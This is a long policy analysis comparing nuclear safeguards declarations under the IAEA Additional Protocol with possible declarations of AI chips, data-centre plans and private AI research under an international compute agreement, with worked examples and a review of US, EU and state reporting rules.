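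The sum can't include every gaming card in the country. If 100,000 people owned an RTX 4090, their cards would equal about 33,500 H100s. A more practical rule would be to count cards in bulk and drop them from the sum when individual players buy them. Rebuilding 1,000 H100-equivalents would then take nearly 3,000 cards, and collecting that many might show up in sales records. The same rule could apply to driving computers once they are in cars, since a buyer would need 10,000 cars to get the same capacity.

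The warehouse should get no exemption, because chips without a stated use could go anywhere. But they are fairly easy to check. Chips in boxes do no calculations, so inspectors could seal the room and return occasionally to examine the seals.

The weather service is harder to check. Its 2,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks, so Ruritania's entry might become false within a month of an official signing it. The weather service should therefore have to keep records of its chips' work, as an AI data center would.

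### Why chips change use more easily than glaze

Firing a uranium glaze fixes the uranium in a thin layer of glass on each plate. To recover it, someone would have to collect a great many plates, dissolve the glaze and purify the uranium. This would take a lot of work for little uranium, so the IAEA can reasonably stop asking about it.

A chip's owner can change its use by loading different software, which can take minutes and leaves no mark on the chip. The owner can then reverse the change before inspectors arrive. Companies have made such changes openly. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, began in 2017 by using graphics processors to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Workshops in China have also rebuilt RTX 4090 gaming cards for use in AI servers.

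AI and non-AI work can also be hard to separate. Some weather services now train AI models to make forecasts, so the same H100s might run a physics simulation in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Neither use is suspicious, but a single code would not describe both.

For these reasons, most accelerators have no true "non-AI end-use form". The closest equivalent is dispersal, when thousands of owners each have one chip in a car or home computer. Software locks on chips could also help, though a determined government might find a way around them.

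The MIRI draft avoids the problem by disregarding what chips are used for. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so a cluster above the limit needs monitoring if its owner could configure it for AI. The draft's exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology apply to training runs, which the coalition's technical body can examine, and not to chips. Under this approach Ruritania's weather computer would be in a declared facility like any other large cluster, and inspectors would refer to the use code only to learn what kind of work to expect.

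### Waste that still contains plutonium

Reprocessing used fuel leaves waste that contains small amounts of plutonium. Article 2.a.(viii) covers intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 on which safeguards have ended. Each year, states report any change in its location. They must also give at least 180 days' notice before processing it further, unless they are only repackaging it or preparing it for storage or disposal without separating elements.

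Ruritania reports that it has moved 15 cement blocks, containing 35 grams of plutonium and 40 grams of highly enriched uranium, from its research site to a waste store. It also gives notice that it plans to process a tank of liquid waste containing 180 grams of plutonium, recovering the plutonium and turning the waste into glass. The work is to begin on 30 November 2002, 212 days after the date of the declaration.

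The tank holds 16 times as much plutonium as Ruritania has exempted in total. Safeguards on it had ended, but Ruritania now thinks it can recover the plutonium. Whether material is recoverable depends on the available methods and how much a government is willing to spend, so this can change. The notice gives the IAEA time to ask what will happen to the plutonium.

States can also voluntarily report neptunium and americium in reprocessing waste. Both can be used in weapons, but the IAEA judged in 2004 that states had separated too little neptunium to justify detailed accounting. It added that this could change if states adopted new ways of treating waste.

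### How long do accelerators last?

Owners often retire accelerators that still work, because newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity. In their 2025 accounts, Amazon assumed a life of five years for some of its servers and Meta assumed five and a half for most of its own. These are estimates of when the companies will replace their servers, not of when the chips will fail. Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, and cloud companies were still renting it out five years later. A chip that is too expensive for a cloud company to run could still be valuable to a government that can't buy new ones.

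Some chips do fail. In 2024 Meta reported that faults in H100s or their memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 of the chips. If every interruption had meant a permanent failure, about 9 percent of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. The real share was probably lower, because operators can restart or repair many faulty chips.

Even at a lower failure rate of 5 percent a year, Ruritania would report 1,800 of the 36,000 accelerators at the Millbrook campus as broken each year, equivalent to 4,500 H100s. If Ruritania could remove these chips from the inventory without proving they were broken, and they actually worked, it could use them to perform 10^24 operations in less than a week.

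Inspectors could look for unusual failure rates. If Millbrook reported 15 percent while similar campuses reported 5 percent, inspectors could ask why, although a bad batch of chips or a cooling fault might explain the difference. A state that exaggerated its failures only slightly would be hard to catch this way.

### When can a chip leave the inventory?

The table shows how an agreement could apply the MIRI draft's rule that chips must be accounted for until officials certify their destruction. The details on storage and repair are suggestions.

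| What happened to the chip | What the owner must provide | Still in the inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Its location, in a sealed room | Yes |
| Broken or under repair | Its location and the fault | Yes |
| Sold | Advance notice, and confirmation from the buyer | Yes, under the new owner |
| Taken apart | Permission, and the location of the processor and memory | Yes, until both are destroyed |
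| Destroyed | A certificate | No |

This is stricter than the nuclear rule, under which safeguards can end on waste that still contains plutonium. An AI agreement can be stricter because destroying a chip is cheap, while getting the last grams of plutonium out of a tank is expensive. Nobody can rebuild a processor from shredded pieces, so a state would not have to report on the scrap afterward.

The AI counterpart of Ruritania's waste tank is a room of retired chips. A state should give notice before it repairs them, moves them or puts them back to work. It could do any of these in days, so requiring 180 days' notice would be excessive. The draft's 14-day notice period for transfers would give inspectors enough time to visit.

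Owners could sell old chips to another declared owner or keep them in storage, so the rule would not force them to destroy useful equipment. They would have to destroy a chip only if they wanted to remove it from the inventory.

### Resale in small lots

Small buyers are harder to follow. Under the draft's commentary, states should monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a dealer could sell A100s one at a time and stay below that threshold. A buyer could collect 50 this way and still have slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s.

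However, the draft also limits the memory in an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s have the same amount, so a seventeenth would put the cluster over the limit. For old chips with plenty of memory, this limit is much tighter than the one on speed.

### Salvaged memory

A broken accelerator may still contain usable memory. On a gaming card, the memory chips are separate from the processor, and workshops can replace them. Some workshops have sold RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. High-bandwidth memory is harder to reuse because the manufacturer bonds it next to the processor in a single package. But 10,000 scrapped H100s contain 50,000 stacks of it, and a country that could not buy new stacks might try to salvage them.

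The draft prohibits anyone from salvaging or reselling parts of decommissioned chips without the technical body's permission. The technical body could approve fans, heat sinks and power supplies in advance, since they add no computing capacity. Any salvaged memory should go into the same accounts as new memory. Otherwise a state could build accelerators with memory stacks that no exporter had reported.

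### Proof of destruction

Inspectors in Iraq had to decide how thoroughly to disable equipment. According to the later United Nations document, they poured cement into the glove boxes that Iraq had used to produce plutonium. They put hot cells out of service by cutting the manipulators, the mechanical arms that workers use from outside, but the cells needed further work. Inspectors also put seals on some items until officials decided whether to destroy them, remove them or monitor their use.

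Removing an accelerator's power connector would be like cutting a manipulator, because a technician could fit a new one. A better procedure would have four steps:

1. The owner reports the serial number and puts the chip in sealed storage.
2. Inspectors check the number against the inventory.
3. The owner shreds the processor and its memory while inspectors watch.
4. The technical body issues a certificate and removes the number from the inventory.

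Secrecy should rarely be an obstacle, because an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off.

The draft also bars states from destroying chips without oversight. If a state said it had shredded 5,000 chips on its own, inspectors would have no way to tell whether it had hidden them instead. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Korea, where it could not confirm the output of dismantled uranium metal laboratories.

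Broken chips are the easiest to fake. Inspectors can read a working chip's serial number electronically, but a dead chip may not respond. An owner could put an H100 label on a worthless part, have it shredded and keep the real chip. To guard against this, inspectors could open some packages at random before shredding and ask the manufacturer to identify the processors. If 100 of Millbrook's 1,800 broken chips were fakes, opening 50 would reveal at least one about 94 percent of the time. If only five were fakes, the same check would usually miss them, but five chips would add little to a secret cluster.

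## Should states declare ten-year plans for AI computing?

Most declarations under the Additional Protocol describe things that already exist, but Article 2.a.(x) requires a state to declare its general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. These include planned research, and the state must declare them once the appropriate authorities have approved them.

An AI agreement should require states to declare their future plans, as the Additional Protocol does, because inspectors could then compare new construction with what the government had said it would build. But ten years is too far ahead to forecast chips usefully, and companies, not governments, make most of the decisions.

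### Three reactors become two

The IAEA guidelines define the appropriate authorities as government offices responsible for long-range fuel-cycle planning. Each entry briefly gives the intended result, the schedule and the locations. If planned research is unrelated to the country's present or planned facilities, the state should explain why it is doing the work.

In October 2001 Ruritania declares that it plans a power station with three reactors of about 1,200 megawatts (MW) each, somewhere in the west of the country. By the update of May 2002 it has chosen a site, Calorica, and reduced the plan to two reactors of 1,300 MW each. It plans to start building the first by February 2005 and the second a year later. The update includes the number of the original entry, so an analyst can compare the two versions.

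The change lowers the station's capacity from 3,600 to 2,600 MW. Reactors of this type need roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year for every 1,000 MW, so Ruritania will need about 200 tonnes less a year. The first declaration also includes a new uranium mine, which Ruritania plans to develop between 2003 and 2006. If the mine went ahead at full size, an analyst could ask who would use the uranium. Ruritania might want to export it, and the IAEA could check later whether it did.

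### When an entry leaves the plan

A planned facility stays in this declaration until its design information is due. For example, Ruritania plans to start building a second reactor at its existing power plant by the end of 2002. If work started on 31 December, the completed design questionnaire would be due by 4 July that year. Ruritania would note this in an update and then drop the entry. Similarly, the planned laser tests in building RA-18 move to the research declaration once they begin.

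So every entry that disappears from the plan should appear in another declaration, unless the state has canceled the project and reported the cancellation. An analyst can check this without visiting a site.

A ten-year plan gives inspectors no new right of access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a State Department analysis of the American version of the Protocol, lists the places inspectors may visit, and locations that appear only in the plan are not among them. This is reasonable when nothing has been built at the location yet.

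### How the wording became narrower

The IAEA staff's first draft covered all plans for the national fuel cycle, including locations where known. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the second draft covered plans that the state owned, funded, authorized or otherwise knew about. The third draft, which went to Committee 24, left out plans that the state merely knew about. Germany had told the Board in December 1995 that companies and scientific bodies planned and paid for much of its nuclear work, often without having to register it with the state.

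In the committee, Germany and Brazil proposed deleting the item, while the Netherlands, Australia, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic wanted to keep it. The final text keeps it in a weaker form. States declare only "general" plans, and only after those plans are approved. The article no longer mentions locations, although the guidelines still include a request for them.

The committee also added the ten-year period. Under the staff's 1996 outline, each state would have reported its own planning horizon, with five and ten years as examples. A common period makes declarations easier to compare and stops a government from choosing a conveniently short one.

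It is still unclear how far the item covers private plans. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Protocol leaves them out. The IAEA's non-binding guidelines ask for both private and government plans if the authorities have approved them. On either reading, a company can keep an unapproved plan to itself. The disagreement matters for plans such as a privately owned reactor that the energy ministry has approved, and in AI it would matter for most of the world's computing capacity.

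### What Britain could declare

Britain publishes enough about its public computing plans to fill in a sample declaration. Its Compute Roadmap of July 2025 promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a first stage of two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol.

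More projects followed in 2026. In January the government paid for new AMD accelerators at Cambridge, according to *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* names four universities that will host further systems, two with graphics processors and two with ordinary processors. The Culham research campus is getting a machine called Sunrise for nuclear fusion research, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*. In June the government added a national AI supercomputer, described in DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

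| Plan | Money and date | What should happen to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion; 20 times its 2025 size by 2030 | Stays, with progress reported each year |
| Expansion at Cambridge | £36 million; six times the capacity by spring 2026 | Moves to the chip inventory when the chips arrive |
| Sunrise at Culham | £45 million; 1.4 MW, due by June 2026 | Moves to the site declaration and chip inventory |
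| Graphics-processor systems at Birmingham and Cambridge | Part of £76 million; running by 2026–27 | Moves to the site declaration and chip inventory |
| National AI supercomputer | £750 million; 2030 | Stays, with the site and chip count added when known |

An analyst would question the first entry. Isambard-AI has about 5,400 accelerators, each comparable to an H100, and twenty times that number is about 109,000, even without counting Dawn. At 2025 prices of about $30,000 each, they would cost $3.3 billion, more than twice the £1 billion in the Roadmap. The government may expect chips to become much better value by 2030, or it may be measuring growth in another way. The government should also say whether the £750 million is part of the earlier sum.

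The entry for Sunrise would be useful because inspectors might learn about a 1.4 MW machine only from a declaration. That power level is far below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centers reliably.

### Plans in Europe, the Gulf and China

Official plans elsewhere use different units. The table converts three of these plans, and the conversion for the United Arab Emirates uses the power figures from the Millbrook example.

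| Plan as announced | Rough size in H100-equivalents | What an entry would still need |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, April 2025: up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | 500,000 with H100s; 1.25 million with GB200 accelerators | Sites and chip types |
| United Arab Emirates, May 2025: a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 | 230,000 in the first stage; 5.8 million at full size | Chip types and a date for completion |
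| China, October 2023: total national computing power of 300 exaFLOP a second by 2025, with 35 percent for AI | 106,000 or 1.6 million, depending on the number format | Sites, number format and a target for later years |

The AI share of China's computing target comes to 105 exaFLOP (10^18 operations) a second. An H100 chip is about 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, so meeting that target would take about 15 times as many chips if it were measured in 32-bit operations. A declaration form should specify the number format or require total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules.

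The Emirati plan would make the best entry of the three. It includes a location, a first date and an amount of power, so inspectors could compare it with satellite images and with chip exports from supplier countries. If the campus reached 400 MW in a year when the planned figure was 200, inspectors could ask about the extra 200 MW.

Inspectors could only compare China's national total with the total in the chip inventory. They could not use it to check whether a particular building was expected. For the European plan, the agreement would also have to settle whether the EU or the host country should declare each site.

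### Most of the capacity is private

Sunrise is far smaller than some of Britain's private projects. Computer Weekly also mentions a one-gigawatt data center that North Lincolnshire Council has approved, and a 500 MW project by the cloud company CoreWeave in Lanarkshire. The first would use about 700 times as much power as Sunrise. If Britain declared only government plans, it would list Sunrise but omit the North Lincolnshire data center.

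A local council such as North Lincolnshire's is also not the kind of authority the IAEA guidelines refer to, because it isn't responsible for planning the country's AI capacity. An AI agreement should therefore count either a planning permit or a grid connection agreement as approval. Grid agreements alone would not be enough, because developers can build their own power supply. The North Lincolnshire plan, for example, includes electricity generation nearby.

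The threshold could be 1 MW, enough to power about 460 GB200 accelerators. That would cover many data centers with no accelerators, but officials could ask applicants what they planned to install. Governments would also need a way to compel companies to answer.

Permits are a poor guide to how much companies will build. A developer may apply for permits in several places and build in only one, or fail to raise the money. Each entry should state whether the project has a permit, financing and a construction date, and analysts should not treat the total of all permits as a forecast.

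Investment figures are even less informative. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reports that the zone will support more than 3,400 jobs, but an inspector could not tell from either the investment or the jobs figure how many chips to expect.

### Can anyone forecast AI computing?

Companies revise their plans quickly. Reported figures for OpenAI's spending on compute through 2030 rose 43 percent during 2026, from about $600 billion to about $856 billion. Governments change their plans too. Britain announced a new compute strategy 11 months after the Roadmap, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Salmon recounts that Labour and its predecessors argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh.

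This is a good reason not to treat plans as promises, but a weaker reason not to collect them. Ruritania cut a third of its planned reactors within seven months and only had to update the entry. A company's revision can also be informative. If OpenAI expected to spend 43 percent more but no country's declaration showed extra capacity, inspectors could ask where the new data centers would be. The extra spending might reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

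A more serious problem is that a government could exploit uncertainty by declaring a plan for "up to 10 gigawatts by 2035" and then claiming that any new building was part of it. Requiring a region, a date and a range for each large project would make this harder. Analysts could also track how much of each plan the state eventually built. If a country regularly completed only a tenth of what it declared, its list would be too vague to rely on, and the technical body could ask for a better one.

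If inspectors found a secret data center that a government had left out of its ten-year plan, the government would find it hard to claim that the building was a normal project it had not yet reported.

### Would plans encourage a race?

A rival that reads about a planned five-gigawatt campus may decide to build a larger one. Governments already take this risk to attract investors. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall calls AI hardware "a race Britain can win" in DSIT's June announcement, which competitors can also read.

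Secret plans are a harder case, because declaring them could prompt a rival to build more. Keeping the declarations confidential would not help much under the MIRI draft, because the United States and China, the two countries most likely to react, would see them all. But disclosure could also calm a rival that had imagined bigger plans. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on whether the agreement caps computing capacity. Under a cap, a country that learned of a rival's plans could lawfully build more only up to a known limit.

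Ruritania's first entry for its power station gave the location only as the west of the country, and Ruritania named Calorica once it had chosen the site. AI developers could limit what their plans reveal in the same way, which would also keep landowners from raising their prices.

### How far ahead should a plan look?

A ten-year plan suits nuclear power because reactors take so long to build. Ruritania declares its power station in 2001 and does not expect to start construction until about 2005. Data centers can be built much faster. In 2024 xAI set up the first phase of its original Colossus data center in Memphis in about four months, inside an existing factory building.

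Other parts of the supply chain are slower. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. New power stations and transmission lines can take even longer.

Forecasts of chip numbers also quickly become less accurate the further ahead they go. Suppose a forecast can be wrong by 40 percent for each year ahead. If all the errors went in the same direction, a three-year forecast could be off by a factor of 2.7 and a ten-year forecast by a factor of 29. If the errors were independent and partly canceled out, the factors would be closer to 1.8 and 2.9. Even then, a ten-year chip forecast would be little help in judging whether a particular cluster was unexpected.

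| Period | What it would cover well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next three years, updated regularly | Data centers with permits, and chip orders | Chip factories and power stations would appear late |
| Up to a fixed date, such as 2030 | Existing national programs | The view ahead shrinks every year |
| Next ten years, updated regularly | Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories | Chip numbers would be little more than guesses |

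Combining the two rolling periods would be best. States would forecast data centers and chips three years ahead and update the figures every 90 days, on the same schedule as the MIRI draft's chip register. They would declare power stations and chip factories ten years ahead and update them once a year. The owner of a data center should submit its design before construction starts and before ordering chips for it, and the data center would then leave the plan.

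A government could exploit a rolling period by repeatedly postponing a project's declared completion date, so that a half-built data hall was always listed as three years from completion. Each update should therefore show the original date next to the new one, and inspectors should be able to visit the construction site when the two are far apart.

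## How can a government declare what private companies do?

Private companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and do much of the research, so a government can't declare either unless the companies report to it first. The negotiators of the Additional Protocol faced a smaller version of this problem with private nuclear research.

Under Article 2.b.(i) of the Additional Protocol, a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, and only research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste processing. The state must still report research in which it is involved.

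A government that asks its companies about their research and gets no reply may have met its obligation under the Additional Protocol. The United States went further and required companies to reply. An AI agreement would also need to require replies, because a weak rule for private work would apply to most of the field.

### The constitutional dispute

The older safeguards agreements contain no exceptions for national constitutions. They mainly concern nuclear material, which governments already regulated closely. The draft Protocol also covered laboratories and workshops that held no nuclear material. Many governments had no legal power to demand information from these sites or admit inspectors to them. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a choice between a much weaker protocol and a large expansion of state control over private business.

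In their first draft, IAEA staff asked for information on all fuel-cycle research "to the extent known" to the state. A later draft dropped that phrase but limited reports on private research to enrichment, reprocessing and waste. Canada told the Board in June 1996 that it would have difficulty providing information on research that did not involve nuclear material. Japan said that governments usually could not get such information from companies or guarantee that it was correct.

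When Committee 24 met the next month, Germany proposed making the whole duty to report subject to national law. Belgium suggested adding "subject to its national laws" or "in accordance with its constitution". The IAEA staff replied that this would give a state "carte blanche" to pass laws that neutralized the Protocol. Algeria, Argentina and Egypt still proposed similar exceptions after the meeting.

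In October the staff restated that, under international law, a state that joins an agreement undertakes to bring its own laws into line and can't use those laws as an excuse for breaking the agreement. Germany then proposed that states report automatically only on work involving the government, and on some private work only when the IAEA asked. The United States and most other speakers opposed moving private research to a paragraph with weaker obligations.

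The compromise came from wording that Japan had suggested. Canada pointed out that if states only had to make "every reasonable effort", the text would not need to mention constitutions. In his next draft, the chairman put the phrase in a separate paragraph on private research, and nobody objected to the change in January 1997. Germany did not get everything it wanted, since states must still report the three sensitive kinds of private research every year without being asked.

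After that, Germany had less need for a general exception. When Algeria asked for one again, Germany answered that most countries would have to adapt their laws to the Protocol, not the other way around.

Egypt also wanted the preamble to mention constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria supported this, but 17 other governments wanted the sentence removed. They argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it decides to join a treaty. The final preamble says only that the IAEA must respect "the rights of individuals", along with safety and security rules.

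The committee had the same argument about inspections. Spain, supported by Japan, said that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. Spain wanted a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest. The result was the rule that lets a state offer other means when it can't admit inspectors to a private laboratory.

### What the compromise cost

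States don't have to report private research on conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors or critical facilities. If a company designed a new reactor with its own money and the state had no part in the work, the design would not appear in the research declaration.

For the three sensitive areas, the main loss was that an omission alone did not prove a violation. If a government left out a private enrichment laboratory, the IAEA could show a violation only with evidence that the government knew about the laboratory, took part in its work or had barely tried to find it.

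The committee kept the firm duty to report on equipment factories, and according to Rosenthal and colleagues, states must pass whatever laws they need to collect those reports. This duty is the better precedent for chips and data centers, which are also privately owned and are much easier for a government to find than a research project.

### From signature to law in the United States

As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted the Protocol voluntarily, with the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. According to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the government intended to have its regulations in place before the Protocol took effect.

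That took more than ten years. Companies now report under two sets of rules. The *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cover most private companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Changes To Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) cover companies that hold nuclear licenses.

| Date | Step |
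|---|---|
| 12 June 1998 | The United States signs its Additional Protocol |
| 9 May 2002 | President Bush sends it to the Senate |
| 31 March 2004 | The Senate consents to ratification |
| 18 December 2006 | The implementing act becomes law |
| 4 February 2008 | An executive order divides the work among agencies |
| 31 October 2008 | The Commerce Department issues its final rule |
| 23 December 2008 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues its final rule |
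| 6 January 2009 | The Protocol enters into force |

The information the government already collected did not cover everything it had to declare. *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's later justification for the forms, reviews what other agencies collect. No agency collected information on privately funded fuel-cycle research. Plant design questionnaires described the building that held nuclear material but not the other buildings on the site. An energy survey counted operating and standby uranium mines but not permanently closed ones.

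Most uranium mines and mills reported to state governments, and the federal government had no direct access to those reports. AI reporting could develop the same gap, because California and New York have passed their own AI laws.

### One company's paperwork

Suppose that in March 2009 a private company in Idaho called Pinewater starts developing a new way to separate plutonium from used fuel. It has no government funding and tests its equipment with non-radioactive substitutes, so it needs no nuclear license. Internationally, its work comes under the weaker duty in Article 2.b.(i), but US law requires Pinewater to report it.

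The company's first report is due on 31 January 2010. The draft *Report Handbook for Locations* (2008) shows which forms it would need:

| Form | What Pinewater would enter |
|---|---|
| AP-1 | A company official's signed statement that the report is true and complete to the best of their knowledge |
| AP-2 | The address, the coordinates, and a contact and a substitute for inspections |
| AP-4 | The location and a general description of the private research |

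If the Energy Department had paid for the research, Pinewater would use form AP-3 instead of AP-4. If Pinewater also made tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction, which are on the Annex I list, it would also file form AP-5. The federal government has a firm duty to the IAEA to report the tanks and a weaker one to report the private research, but Pinewater must report both.

The bureau combines Pinewater's information with reports from other companies and agencies, and the United States sends the declaration to the IAEA by 15 May. If nothing changes during 2010, Pinewater can file a one-form "No Changes Report" (AP-17) the following January. If the company finds a mistake, it has 30 days to correct it. Pinewater must file a final report when the research ends.

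The bureau can also ask companies for information to check that they have followed the rules. In 2008 it expected to make 25 such requests a year, each taking a company less than two hours. Companies must keep their records for three years. The annual deadline is still 31 January, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Additional Protocol* website.

The implementing act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, an amount that has since risen with inflation. Someone who knowingly breaks the rules can also face a criminal fine and up to five years in prison.

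### Trade secrets and a visit

The act exempts everything the government obtains under the Protocol from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so Pinewater does not need to mark each page as confidential. The report also contains only a location and a general description of the research.

If the IAEA read a conference paper suggesting that Pinewater's equipment was much larger than its report implied, an inspection could reveal more, but the IAEA would normally ask the US government first. The bureau would pass the question to Pinewater, which would answer on form AP-15. The draft handbook gave companies 15 days to respond.

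If the answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA could request a visit with 24 hours' notice. The bureau would call the contact listed on form AP-2 and, if there was time, send an advance team to help Pinewater prepare. A US host team would accompany the inspectors.

The only organization to comment on the proposed Commerce rule asked who would decide what counted as confidential business information. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the owner was initially responsible for deciding. Pinewater could therefore ask to cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. But the head of the host team decides which areas and records inspectors see, after consulting the company. Pinewater does not have to write a managed access plan in advance, although nuclear plants that the IAEA has selected for safeguards must have one ready.

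Pinewater could also refuse entry. The government would then need a warrant, because the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. The act keeps Environmental Protection Agency employees off visits to private facilities, so companies have less reason to refuse out of fear that the host team includes their pollution inspector.

An AI agreement would need similar protection for employees' privacy and company secrets, but with faster warrants, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run within days. A court could approve a standard warrant form in advance, so officials would only have to add the address and the reason for the visit.

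### How much work is it?

In 2008, the US government estimated that compliance would take 129 respondents a total of 3,357 hours a year. Reports would take 2,161 of those hours, or about 17 per respondent. Only two visits a year across all respondents, at 576 hours each, would account for most of the rest.

Later estimates are lower. The bureau's renewal notice of December 2023, *Additional Protocol to the U.S. - International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, estimates a total of 920 hours a year for 549 respondents, or less than two hours each. Individual responses take between 23 minutes and six hours. The earlier and later totals may not cover the same tasks.

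Detailed accounting takes far longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimates that complying with its rules, which also cover the accounts of nuclear material, takes 11 respondents 4,026 hours a year, or 366 hours each. Similarly, an AI company could describe a research project in an afternoon, but recording what its chips were doing would take considerable work.

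### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

The United States came close to adopting a reporting rule for AI computing. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require reports from AI companies. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have applied to companies that met either threshold, or planned to within six months:

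- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- having a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second.

Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and then had 30 days to answer its questions about training, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. Under Biden's order, companies also had to report the location and computing power of each large cluster, which is most of what a chip inventory would need.

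The thresholds were high. Counted in 16-bit operations, the cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. The invented Millbrook campus, with computing power equal to 90,000 H100s, would fall just short, even though it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Counted in 8-bit operations, the campus would exceed the threshold, so a final rule would have needed to specify the number format.

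President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. The nuclear reporting rules have lasted longer because they are based on a treaty and an act of Congress. An AI agreement would need a similar legal basis, or a new president could end the reporting on the first day in office.

### What must companies tell the European Union?

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The company training it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

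Companies must also document how much computation, time and energy training took, and give these figures to the Commission on request. Analysts could use them to estimate the number of chips, but the company does not have to say where the chips are or what else it uses them for.

A separate EU rule covers part of that gap. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use and floor area every year by 15 May, which is also the Protocol's deadline. 500 kilowatts could power about 280 GB200 accelerators. Operators do not have to report how many accelerators they have, but officials would know which buildings to ask about.

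The AI Act generally excludes models developed only for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission little information about new training methods. Its penalties suit the AI industry better than those in the US nuclear law. The original US penalty was $25,000, less than the price of one H100, while the Commission can fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

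### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

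The summaries are useful because they cover models a company has not released. An inspector could not learn from them how many chips the company owns or which training methods it is developing.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. A register of companies would be a good start for an AI declaration, since officials need to know which companies to send the forms to.

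### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Auditors might see far more inside a company than it would have to disclose on a government form. But press accounts of the accord mention no duty to report computing capacity or research to the government. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of data centers, are not among the signatories. Nvidia's participation could be valuable because its sales records show who bought most of the world's accelerators. But a government would need the records themselves, not just an auditor's opinion of Nvidia's controls.

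### What could a government declare abroad?

A government also needs the legal right to pass company information to an international body. The US nuclear act was written for that purpose. The AI measures have domestic or European aims, and their confidentiality rules differ.

| Measure | Computing capacity | Private research | Sharing the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule proposed in 2024 | Clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Training runs above 10^26 operations | Confidential unless the president found that secrecy harmed national defense |
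| EU AI Act | Computation used to train a model, but no list of chips | Little before release | Possible with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
| California law | Nothing | Risks from internal models, but not training methods | The state can pass incident reports to the federal government |
| New York law | Nothing | Safety plans and incidents, but not training methods | Would need to go through the federal government |
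| White House accord | Nothing in press accounts | Nothing in press accounts | No reports to share |

The EU is closest to being able to make a declaration. It could list the most capable models on its market, the computation used to train each one, and the data centers that use the most power. It would still need a rule allowing it to send confidential details to an inspection agency, because the AI Act's provision on sharing them refers only to the regulators of other countries.

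The United States has more of the leading developers but could declare less. California can't make a treaty with a foreign government, but it could give federal officials some information about incidents. Those officials could add what they know from export licenses and public sources, but that would not give them a count of the chips inside the country.

Small companies would be missing from the declarations under all five measures. Suppose a startup called Ashdown rents 64 H100s and finds a way to train models with 30 percent less computation. In a year at 40 percent of full speed, its chips would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is below the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft and less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. None of the measures would require Ashdown to describe its research.

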